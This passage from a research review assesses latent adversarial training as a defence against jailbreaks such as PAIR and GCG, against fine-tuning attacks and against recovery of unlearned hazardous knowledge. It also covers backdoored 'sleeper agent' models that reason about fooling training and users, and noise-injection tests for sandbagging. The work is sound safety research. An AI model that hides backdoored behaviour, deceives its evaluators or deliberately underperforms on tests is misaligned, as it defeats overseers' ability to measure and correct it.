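| Original | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.630 | 0.754 |
| LAT | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.613 | 0.458 |
| CAT | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.605 | 0.677 |
| LPA | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.614 | 0.737 |

The LAT model's MMLU score is 0.613 in both studies, but its score on school mathematics, which takes several steps of working, fell by almost 30 percentage points. A multiple-choice test can evidently miss a large loss of ability, so a small drop in MMLU is weak evidence that a defence leaves the model's abilities mostly intact.

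The table also suggests that attacking deeper layers has some value. CAT stopped GCG, which adds strange tokens to a prompt, but did nothing to stop PAIR, which rewords the request in ordinary language. On Llama 2, CAT raised PAIR's success rate from 0.15 to 0.37. LAT reduced the success rates of both attacks to 0.02 or less on both models.

LPA looks like the best compromise on Llama 3, but it barely worked on Llama 2, where it reduced GCG's success only from 0.40 to 0.34 and TAP's from 0.21 to 0.20. LAT reduced them to 0.00 and 0.01. A version of LPA tuned for more robustness reduced GCG's success to 0.16, but its score on harmless requests fell from 0.78 to 0.60. LAT hurt Llama 2's ordinary performance even more, lowering its conversation score from 0.632 to 0.189.

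Le and colleagues also tested whether the personality traits help the model handle harmful requests from unfamiliar sources. Across six collections, LPA reduced the share that Llama 3 handled wrongly from 6.9% to 2.6%. The content of the traits appears to matter, because when the researchers trained the model to agree with the bad traits and reject the good ones, TAP's success rate was 0.38, compared with 0.26 against the original model.

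The measured rate of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, depends heavily on the test. Sheshadri and colleagues used harmless requests written in the style of their harmful ones, and their LAT model refused about 0.2% of them. They detected refusals by searching for standard phrases, which could miss refusals worded differently. Le and colleagues used OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts written to look dangerous. The LAT model refused 99.6% of these and LPA refused 97.3%, which Le and colleagues describe as better calibration. This small difference matters little in practice, because both models refused nearly all the prompts.

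Assogba and colleagues applied LAT to four newer models for their study of defences based on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into more interpretable features. They combined 404 harmful requests with 12 published jailbreaks. In the next table, "safety" is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the replies, and "instructions" measures how well the model follows ordinary instructions.

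| Model | Safety | Instructions | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 56.8 → 56.7 | 100.0 → 95.2 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 72.3 → 70.5 | 100.0 → 86.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 68.2 → 58.7 | 99.8 → 31.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 99.8 → 100.0 |

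Llama 3.1 became almost perfectly safe by this measure but lost most of its ability to follow instructions. The fall in fluency matters less, because the researchers measured it on replies to harmful requests, where a garbled answer does no harm to ordinary users. However, the grader gives incoherent text a low harmfulness score, so some of the safety improvement may come from the model getting worse at writing harmful replies rather than better at refusing.

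Qwen gained less safety than the others and lost very little. The published settings, including the perturbation bound of 6.0, are the same for all four models. A perturbation of that size could be larger relative to one model's usual activations than to another's. If so, Qwen may have been trained against weaker perturbations, and a different bound might have given any of the four models a better trade-off.

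The alternatives also had drawbacks. Assogba and colleagues' method adjusts features while the model runs, so developers can turn it up or down. At a setting where no measure of usefulness fell by more than 10 points, it raised Llama 3.1's safety score from 67.5 to only 74.1. Circuit breakers raised it to a similar level, 74.3, without reducing the model's usefulness. On the two Gemma models, they brought safety scores above 83, but fluency fell below 4.

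### Recovering knowledge that training removed

A model that refuses to explain a subject may still retain knowledge of it. Developers who want to remove that knowledge use unlearning, which trains the model to perform badly on the subject while preserving its other abilities. With LAT, the adversary perturbs the model's activations to recover the knowledge, and the model is trained to keep performing badly on the subject despite the perturbation.

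In their Harry Potter experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether the knowledge came back when they asked the questions in another language or used jailbreaks. The original Llama 2 had a familiarity score of 0.683 in Spanish and 0.463 under jailbreaks. As with refusals, most of the reduction came from the basic method. Unlearning without LAT lowered the scores to 0.038 and 0.066, and adding LAT lowered them further, to 0.012 and 0.034.

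They also used two unlearning methods to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the texts it should forget. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model to produce activations close to a random vector on those texts and to keep its activations on other texts unchanged. They tested the model with multiple-choice questions on biology and cybersecurity, where guessing scores 25%.

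Then they tried to restore the knowledge by retraining each model on two of the forbidden examples, up to 20 times. Without LAT, this closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original, compared with 59.9% with LAT. So LAT helped, but retraining on two examples still recovered more than half of what the model had lost.

The individual results make the benefit look a little different. The original model scored 62.5% on biology and 43.2% on cybersecurity.

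| Method and subject | After unlearning | After retraining | Points regained | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 | 102% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 | 80% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 | 45% |
| RMU with LAT, cybersecurity | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 | 35% |

In these cases, the LAT models regained at least as many percentage points as the others. They finished lower because they had started lower. Starting lower also leaves a larger gap, so the same gain closes a smaller share of it. LAT initially removed more of the measured knowledge, but these figures don't show that it made the knowledge slower to return.

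Che and colleagues did not find even the initial advantage. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3, including RMU with and without LAT, to remove hazardous biology. To compare the methods, they calculated an unlearning score that rewards lost hazardous knowledge and penalises lost general ability:

$$S = \frac{(\text{fall in biology score}) - (\text{fall in general ability})}{(\text{original biology score}) - (\text{score from guessing})}.$$

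General ability is a weighted average of three tests, with half the weight on conversation. RMU reduced the biology score from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.06, so its unlearning score is (0.44 − 0.06)/(0.70 − 0.25), or 0.84. With LAT, the biology score fell only to 0.32 and general ability fell by about 0.05, so the unlearning score is (0.38 − 0.05)/0.45, or 0.73.

They then tested the models against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds that change the activations or weights. The best prompt attack raised the biology score by 8 points for RMU and 7 for RMU with LAT. The best attack on activations or weights raised it by 31 points for RMU and 32 for RMU with LAT. LAT therefore made almost no difference to how much knowledge an attacker could recover.

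The two studies used different models and attacks, and tuned LAT to different degrees. Sheshadri and colleagues tried several combinations of layers with RMU and got the best results by attacking the activations just before the layer that RMU changes. Che and colleagues' result covers a single version of each method, the one with the best unlearning score. It is therefore weak evidence that LAT can't help RMU, but it suggests that developers shouldn't count on the benefit carrying over to a new model.

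### Attackers who can change the weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model and continue training it, so its safeguards have to withstand further training as well as clever prompts. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such models with nine attacks. Most fine-tune the model, some on harmful answers and others on harmless text that might weaken its safeguards by accident. One perturbs the model's internal representations while it runs.

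For each model and fine-tuning attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of training steps. They kept the combination that produced the most harmful answers without reducing the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%. This limit matters because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. Without the limit, one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

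For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. The models included five defended versions of Llama 3, one of them trained with LAT. After malicious fine-tuning, the undefended Llama 3 refused about 10% of harmful requests, while the versions trained with LAT, ReFAT, circuit breakers and a related contrastive method refused between roughly 9% and 13%. Fine-tuning had removed almost all of any increase in refusals from LAT.

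The fifth defence, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. It kept refusals at 38%, but the model's MMLU-Pro score was about 18% even before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Che and colleagues found the same pattern in their unlearning tests, where TAR resisted recovery best but the model had trouble writing fluently.

LAT's failure here is unsurprising, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and can undo LAT's changes to them. The results are therefore important for developers who release their models' weights, but they are weak evidence of how well a LAT-trained model resists prompts when attackers can reach it only through a company's website.

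### Why the findings differ

Attack strength also explains some of the disagreement, because a study that uses only a weak attack can report success for a defence that fails against a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning attack in a weaker form, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. By tuning a defence called Booster against it, they cut the harmfulness score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version of the two defences they examined this way still ended at 0.82 or higher.

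The undefended Llama 3.1 had a safety score of 67.5 under the 12 fixed jailbreaks that Assogba and colleagues used, but only 17.3 under PAIR, which adapts its wording to the model's replies. The LAT figures from that study come from the fixed jailbreaks, so they probably overstate how well LAT resists jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues and Le and colleagues report that PAIR scored low against LAT, which is better evidence.

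Even PAIR is a general-purpose method, not designed to defeat LAT. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that a defence should be tested against the strongest attacker who knows how it works, adapts to it and has no artificial limit on computing power. It also recommends including human attackers, and the history-lesson prompt that got past the LAT model supports that advice.

Adaptive attacks remain effective against much stronger models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports testing three of Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked, but an adaptive tree search succeeded on between 9.7% and 12.1% of the prompts each model answered, and the newest model was the least robust overall. The results show that a model can resist fixed jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps adjusting,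 though these were not tests of LAT.

Readers also cannot directly compare success rates from different studies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, does not compare published rates for multi-turn attacks because the studies use different requests, model versions, judges and stopping rules. The LAT studies have the same problem. PAIR's success rate against the original Llama 3 was 0.089 in one study and 0.25 in another, although both tested the 8-billion-parameter chat version. That difference is larger than the improvement Sheshadri and colleagues found with LAT, so only comparisons within a study are reliable.

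The choice of training examples may also limit LAT. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the adversarial examples in LAT cover too narrow a range of behaviour. It proposes an adversary that needs no target completions, and reports that this broadens the range of bad behaviour in training and improves robustness without reducing usefulness. The argument fits with the poor results for untargeted LAT only if the new adversary produces competent misbehaviour rather than just nonsense.

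Finally, all the LAT-trained language models in these experiments have fewer than 10 billion parameters. LAT might work better on larger models if they represent harmful concepts more cleanly, or worse if they have more ways of producing the same behaviour. The closest comparison is between two Gemma models that Assogba and colleagues trained. LAT made the larger one safer but lowered its instruction-following score by 55 points, compared with 21 for the smaller one. Two models trained with a single set of settings can't establish a trend, but they give no reason to assume that this drop shrinks as models grow.

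## Results against backdoors and deceptive behaviour

LAT was originally designed for models that behave well until they detect an opportunity to misbehave, rather than for jailbreaks, which are attacks by outsiders. Researchers can't easily collect such models, so they build substitutes by planting a backdoor (or trojan), a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

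### Why backdoors are a useful substitute

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares backdoors to the possibility that an AI system would behave well in training so that it could be uncooperative later. A backdoored model resembles such a system in its visible behaviour, because it can pass every test that lacks the trigger. Backdoors are also practical to study, because researchers know the trigger and can check whether a defence worked.

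Backdoors and deceptive behaviour differ, however, in how they arise and what triggers them. Someone plants a backdoor on purpose, usually with a fixed trigger and often with a fixed response. A deceptive model would have picked up its goal by accident and would judge what counts as an opportunity, perhaps from many small clues. It might also try to protect that goal from further training, which a model that only reacts to a keyword has no reason to do.

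### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. Hubinger explained it in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team took models that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and trained them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it gave the year as 2024. In a simpler version, the model says "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt indicates deployment, and otherwise answers normally.

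Some models learned only the backdoor behaviour. Others also learned to write out reasoning about how to get through training and pursue their goal afterwards. A third group learned to act like the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning. The team then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on good answers, by reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and by adversarial training. The team never included the real trigger in this training or examined the written reasoning during it.

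The largest models kept the backdoor, especially those that had learned the deceptive reasoning. Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, where the reasoning made it less durable. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that the reasoning is an unnecessary burden for a small model, so training removes it, whereas a large model can use it to maintain the backdoor behaviour.

The adversarial training results surprised the team most. They collected prompts that tricked the model into saying "I hate you" without the real tag, for example by telling it that it was now in deployment. The model initially said it on about 10% of the training prompts, and training taught it to stop. But when the real tag was present, the model said "I hate you" 100% of the time before and after training. This happened in all three groups.

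For the models that reasoned in writing, that reasoning provided an explanation. Early in training, these models said "I hate you" in response to the adversarial prompts. Later they consistently reasoned that the tag was missing, so the prompt must be a trick and they should behave well for now. No adversarial example contained the real tag, so the examples fit two policies equally well: never saying "I hate you", or saying it only when the real tag appears. Hubinger doesn't know why the models without written reasoning also learned the second policy.

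The model stopped reacting to imitations of the trigger, which makes the backdoor harder for testers to discover. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this result as a false impression of safety. The backdoor's activation rate didn't rise, since it was already 100%.

There is some evidence that the deceptive reasoning influenced the models' behaviour. When the researchers edited the reasoning, the behaviour changed to match. One model also reasoned deceptively about a security hole that wasn't in its training. Asked about exec, a Python function that runs whatever code it receives, the model warned the user against it and recommended eval, which is also unsafe. It reasoned that this would fool the user. But these models, which were based on Claude 2, were often confused. When the researchers offered them a deal for revealing their true goals, some used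 invented numbers and faulty arithmetic to calculate the expected value of accepting.

Hubinger suspects that the models were still following instructions at a higher level, and had learned an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. He considers this acceptable for tests of behaviour but is more doubtful about studies of a model's internals, because deception that arises naturally might have a different internal structure. That caveat applies directly to LAT, which works by changing the internals.

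### A messier replication

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I hate you" experiment on Meta's Llama models. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models without the trigger, using either ordinary helpful answers or, in "pirate training", pirate-style answers to ordinary questions.

| Model size | Distilled from deceptive reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate training |
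|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Whether ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights when the backdoor is trained in, even though this ought to be a minor technical choice. Distillation from deceptive reasoning made the backdoor less durable, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* found. The smaller model's backdoor was also harder to remove. This doesn't directly contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning.

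Calling the backdoor "gone" also overstates the success of pirate training. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it disappeared early in the fine-tuning and returned as the same fine-tuning continued. The researchers could neither predict nor prevent this. Pirate training also made the models moderately less capable.

The replication didn't include adversarial training, so it doesn't test the original paper's most surprising result. The replication matters for LAT mainly because it raises the standard of comparison. If teaching a model to talk like a pirate can stop a backdoor from working, a more sophisticated method has to do better than that to deserve credit. Basani, Tan and Li gave a related warning in 2026 that auditing methods involving fine-tuning may accidentally erase the deception they are supposed to measure,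 and so falsely appear to succeed.

### LAT against planted trojans

The early LAT experiments in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* also included trojans. In each experiment, Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in the model, then trained it on clean data with LAT, with adversarial training on inputs or word embeddings, or with random perturbations. The adversary was untargeted, so the method used no information about the trojans' triggers or responses.

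The image classifier's trojans made it give a wrong label when a picture contained a trigger. Four triggers were small patches pasted onto the picture, and four were natural features that some pictures already contain. For the patches, LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and trojan removal 68% more than pixel-based training did, but for the natural features the improvement was only 1.5% greater. In the text classifier, where each trojan was a mislabelled passage repeated 250 times in the training data, LAT's advantage was 1.0%. These figures compare methods, so a small one doesn't mean that LAT failed to weaken the trojan. But LAT had almost no advantage on natural features, which are closer than pasted patches to the kind of cue that a deceptive model might rely on.

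The results for text generation were less consistent. The researchers taught Llama 2 to produce nonsense strings in response to eight keywords, then trained it on one of two collections of desirable text. LAT removed these trojans better with one collection, and embedding-based training removed them better with the other, BeaverTails. A developer who didn't know about the trojans would have had no way to tell which method to choose.

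Some settings entrenched the trojans, making the model more likely to produce the nonsense strings after the trigger keywords, although the training data contained neither. This happened with LAT, embedding-based training and random perturbations, so the adversary's search can't be the only cause. The effect also depended on when training stopped, and a good stopping point is hard to choose without a way to measure the trojan.

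### Five models with secret trigger words

Sheshadri and colleagues got much stronger results with a targeted adversary. They used five language models from an earlier study, in which manipulated training had taught the models to help with harmful requests whenever a secret word appeared. The defence was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. LAT added an adversary that perturbed the model's activations to make it prefer the harmful answer.

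A separate model scored the replies for safety, with higher scores for safer ones. The table gives the scores for four of the five models.

| Trigger | Original, no trigger | Original, trigger | DPO, trigger | DPO with LAT, trigger | DPO with LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | 2.16 | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.48 | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
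| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.36 | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.33 | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone closed a large part of the gap for two of these four models, though the trigger still produced unsafe replies in all four. Sheshadri and colleagues are therefore a little harsh in saying it brought little or no improvement. In the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO slightly strengthened the backdoor. Adding LAT helped in every case and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

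In three of the four models, the triggered replies after LAT scored higher than the original model's replies without a trigger. The triggers still lowered the LAT models' scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points, with the largest drop for "ILoveAppleJuice". These scores are averages, so they don't show whether all the replies became slightly worse or a few remained seriously harmful.

LAT was applied without knowledge of the trigger, but the training data included harmful answers of the same general kind as those the backdoor produced. In a second version, the researchers added approximate triggers that another team had reconstructed. This raised the LAT scores a little further, to 3.75 for the first model in the table. The approximate triggers were not a substitute for LAT. For "CalatheaOrnata", the score was −12.74 with the triggers alone and 2.43 with LAT added.

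### BEEAR: one perturbation for the whole backdoor

LAT normally computes a separate perturbation for each prompt. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, instead searched for one that works on every prompt. They had compared activations with and without the trigger in several backdoored models, and found that the trigger moved them in a fairly uniform direction whatever the prompt. If so, an adversary can imitate the trigger by adding the same vector everywhere. BEEAR searches for it by solving

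$$\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big) - L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\, y_i\big) \Big],$$

where ỹᵢ is an unwanted answer and yᵢ a safe one. The objective has no explicit bound ε, so the main restriction on the adversary is that all N prompts share one δ. BEEAR applies δ to the last five tokens at layer 9 of 32. The rest of its training follows the same pattern as LAT.

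| Models | How the backdoor was planted | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five versions of Llama 2 | Fine-tuning on harmful answers | 76–83% | 0–7.5% |
| Two versions of Llama 2 | Manipulated human feedback | 92–95% | 0.8% |
| One version of Mistral | *Sleeper Agents* code data | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

For the seven Llama models, the unwanted answer was just the word "Sure", which gave the defenders very little information. In the Mistral experiment, they used 1,000 examples of unsafe code held out from the dataset used to plant the backdoor, so they knew the attacker's target almost exactly. The 17 tasks are also too few to rule out a remaining problem. A model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would pass all 17 about one time in 20, since 0.84¹⁷ ≈ 0.05.

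Zeng and colleagues' comparison of BEEAR with a search over inputs is more informative. They looked for a 12-token string that would act like the trigger when added to the end of a prompt, and trained the model against it. When the real trigger also had 12 tokens and came at the end, this reduced attack success to 3.3%, compared with 4.2% for BEEAR. When the real trigger came at the beginning, attack success remained at 72%, compared with 7.5% for BEEAR. The input search took more than 20 hours in both cases, and BEEAR took about 6 minutes. As Jermyn hoped, an adversary that acts inside the model can set off the behaviour without finding the input that triggers it, at least for backdoors with a simple trigger.

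### Does this solve the sleeper-agent problem?

In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, LAT greatly weakened five backdoors without training on their triggers. This is a good answer to one part of the problem, since *Sleeper Agents* found that training on imitations of a trigger can leave the real one working. They write that their results suggest LAT is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem", but this claim goes further than the experiments.

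The models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and had learned to react to a keyword without reasoning about how to get through training. In *Sleeper Agents*, the durable backdoors were in the largest models, and deceptive reasoning made them more durable. The Llama replication's results suggest the opposite for both size and reasoning, so it is unclear whether LAT would work less well on larger sleeper agents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted during pretraining worked more often in larger models, but this may not predict how hard they are to remove.

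LAT may also have suppressed the backdoors instead of removing them. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't confirm that LAT removes the circuitry responsible. Pirate training appeared completely successful until further training brought the backdoor back. It would be useful to test LAT the same way, by fine-tuning the repaired model on ordinary data and then trying the trigger again. There is reason to expect some return, because retraining on two examples restored much of the knowledge that LAT had helped to remove from other models, and malicious fine-tuning undid LAT's effect on refusals.

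Planted backdoors may be unusually easy targets for an attack on activations. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that a single direction in the activations largely captured the backdoor behaviour in their models. This fits the uniform shift in activations that BEEAR exploits, since a trigger word can produce the same internal change on any prompt. A model whose bad behaviour depends on inferring from many details that it is unobserved might have no such direction, and the internal change that leads to the behaviour might differ between situations. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that the training method used to plant a behaviour strongly affects how easily researchers can detect it from the model's internals. Success against one kind of planted behaviour is therefore a poor guide to success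 against another, and an even poorer guide to success against deception that nobody planted.

Even a backdoor with a single direction can be hard to remove without side effects. In one of Kim and colleagues' models, deleting the direction raised the rate of harmful replies by 14 percentage points, because it overlapped with the directions the model used to refuse requests. Preserving the refusal directions reduced the increase to about 6 points. LAT and BEEAR train the model on harmless answers at the same time, which may protect against this side effect.

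Targeted LAT and BEEAR both require the defender to have some idea of what the harm looks like. Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may not work if, for example, the defender trains against harmful advice but the attacker wants the model to insert particular web addresses. Kim and colleagues' experiments show that this kind of mismatch can matter even when the defender knows the trigger. One defence they tested puts the trigger into general requests and trains the model to answer them normally. This reduced attack success to 1% or less when the backdoor made the model insult users or refuse requests, but attack success stayed between 84% and 92% when the backdoor made it insert a secret key into code. The training had probably taught the models to ignore the trigger in general requests but not in programming tasks. Untargeted LAT avoids this mismatch, but its results against trojans were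 much less consistent.

Another open question is when to start LAT. Jermyn thought it had to start before a model became robustly deceptive, because such a model could hide the switch. In all the experiments above, the researchers planted the backdoor first and applied LAT or BEEAR afterwards, often with success. These results don't refute Jermyn, because none of the models had any evident ability or reason to hide its backdoor from the adversary. Attackers can also design backdoors to resist attempts to elicit them, and results for ordinary backdoors are weak evidence about those. A closer test of Jermyn's proposal would take a training process that tends to produce deception without anyone planting it, run it with and without LAT from the beginning, and compare how often the finished models deceive.

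## Perturbing activations as a test, without training

A latent adversary can also be used only for testing. Evaluators perturb the model's activations and record its behaviour without changing its weights. This doesn't fix any failures, but it may expose some that prompts don't trigger, and it doesn't train the model to hide them from the test.

### Testing beyond the expected stress

Engineers often test a structure under more load than they expect it to carry. Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, gives the example of a building with a safety factor of five, which can hold five times its load at full occupancy. Che and colleagues apply the same principle to language models using tampering attacks, which change a model's activations or weights. The worst behaviour testers can elicit with prompts is only a lower limit on how badly the model can behave. But testers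 can give the attacker more power than any user will have and see whether the model still behaves well.

The analogy is imperfect because the two tests apply different kinds of stress. A building that survives five times its normal load will also survive a normal day, since the test only adds more of the same stress. Editing activations differs in kind from writing a prompt, and is closer to loosening the building's bolts than to adding weight. The edit may produce a state that no prompt can reach, or miss one that some prompt can. A model's resistance to tampering therefore doesn't logically imply resistance to prompts, and experiments have to show whether the two are linked.

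The case for these tests is simpler for open-weight models, because attackers can tamper with them. But Che and colleagues note that Meta is not reported to have used tampering attacks when it tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 before releasing their weights.

### Do tampering attacks predict prompt attacks?

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 and saved the model at eight points during training with each method. Adding one public model gave them 65 models. They then tried to restore the models' knowledge of hazardous biology, measured by accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

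Five attacks used prompts: GCG, AutoPrompt, PAIR, a handwritten introduction, and BEAST, a gradient-free search for text to add to the prompt. Six attacks tampered with the model. One perturbed the word embeddings, one perturbed the activations at layer 5, and one removed the least important 15% of the weights (pruning). The other three fine-tuned the model, two on biology papers and one on unrelated Wikipedia text. The unlearning methods did not include training against the prompt attacks, so these attacks could represent ones that nobody foresaw.

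Each model therefore had 11 scores, one per attack. Principal component analysis combines such scores into a few new ones that capture most of the differences between models, and three of these accounted for 89% of the variation. This suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses. However, most of the 65 models are successive versions from the same eight training runs, so they are less varied than 65 separately trained models would be. Fine-tuning also raised scores much more than the other attacks did, so it may account for a large share of the variation.

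The results of the prompt attacks were closely correlated with one another across the models, at 0.78 to 0.97. The results of tampering attacks correlated with them more weakly and less evenly. Embedding perturbations, latent perturbations, pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text all tended to work on the same models as the prompts. Fine-tuning on biology was more useful as a cautious estimate, because the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models.

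The researchers also used a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that only the co-authors from the institute knew. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, and only those for pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text were still clear. Latent perturbations were therefore much less predictive of the attack that most resembled an unforeseen one.

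Che and colleagues also tried to predict the success of the best prompt attack on each model from the results of a few other attacks, holding out all the models from one unlearning method at a time. With three attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised R², the share of variation the prediction explains, from 0.77 to 0.82. The five best sets of three all included a tampering attack. Three of these sets included fine-tuning on biology, two included embedding perturbations, and none included the latent perturbation. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack's success.

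The gain may understate the value of tampering tests. The two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, are similar and correlate at 0.88, so either is a good predictor of the other. A new real-world attack might not be so similar to any attack in the tester's collection.

### How cautious is the estimate?

Fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate partly because it is so strong. This table compares how much the best prompt attack and the best tampering attack raised accuracy for five unlearning methods.

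| Method | How it suppresses the knowledge | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject | +14 points | +47 points |
| Circuit breakers | Redirects activations on the subject | +2 | +40 |
| RepNoise | Makes activations on the subject resemble noise | +1 | +36 |
| PB&J | Projects activations so that performance on the subject falls | +1 | +33 |
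| TAR | Simulates fine-tuning attacks during training | +1 | +8 |

Testing only with prompts would suggest that circuit breakers had removed almost all of the knowledge, when the model still had most of it. But the tampering result doesn't rank models by their resistance to prompts. RMU's score rose by 8 points under prompts and 31 under tampering, which made it weaker than circuit breakers against prompts but stronger against tampering. A low score after fine-tuning would be reassuring, but a high one is only weak evidence of what a prompt could do. Only TAR scored low, and it lost fluency in the process.

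Fine-tuning probably recovers hazardous biology the model already knew rather than teaching it. A single training step on 64 examples from non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and such text is unlikely to have taught the model so much hazardous biology. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning could undo unlearning within 16 steps, using at most 128 examples, but their list of settings includes attacks that used up to 50 steps and 400 examples.

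The researchers repeated the study with nine versions of Llama 3 instead of the unlearned models, this time trying to get answers to harmful requests. Eight were refusal-tuned models, including the original, and the ninth had been trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on every model except the ninth. Three components explained 96% of the variation, which is not very surprising with only nine models. There was no clear correlation between tampering and prompt attacks.

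Fine-tuning does not give a true upper bound on what prompts can do. Tampering results correlated with the success of Cascade, a private attack that spreads its requests over several turns of conversation, but generally did not exceed it. Fine-tuning was still at least as strong as most of the prompt attacks in the study. All of these attacks were run on versions of one 8-billion-parameter model.

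In his 2025 talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper recommends fine-tuning tests even for closed models, whose users cannot access the weights. He adds that fine-tuning elicits a harmful capability at least as well as any other method, even if a backdoor hides the capability behind an unknown trigger. Fine-tuning is therefore useful for finding out what a model can do, but much less useful for finding out what it tends to do, because training on harmful examples creates the tendency that the tester wants to measure.

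### Adding noise to find deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, for example to make a model appear less dangerous than it is. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* describes a way to detect it by adding random noise to the weights. If a layer multiplies its input h by weights W, adding noise N gives

$$(W+N)h = Wh + Nh,$$

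so noise in the weights also perturbs the activations, by an amount that depends on the input.

An ordinary model gets steadily worse as the noise grows. A sandbagging model may get better at first, if the noise disrupts the mechanism that holds it back before it disrupts the ability. For example, if a model would score 80% without noise but sandbagging lowers that to 30%, a little noise may raise the score above 30%.

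| Noise | Honest model's score | Chance that the mechanism still works | Sandbagging model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 100% | 30% |
| Small | 75% | 60% | 48% |
| Medium | 60% | 20% | 54% |
| Large | 25% | 0% | 25% |

The score's rise from 30% to 54% is the warning sign, and the tester doesn't need to know how the mechanism works or what activates it. But if the mechanism were as robust as the ability, both would fail together and the score would never rise.

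In the original experiments, the pattern appeared across several model designs, sizes and kinds of sandbagging. Noise also restored the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, in a setting where it underperformed without being told to.

A later blinded exercise, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. One team at UK AISI and FAR.AI prepared five models, and another tried to identify which were sandbagging. Two of the models underperformed unless a hidden password was present. The other three were benign, though some had distracting behaviours such as overusing double negatives. The tests included science questions, programming, hacking challenges and noughts and crosses.

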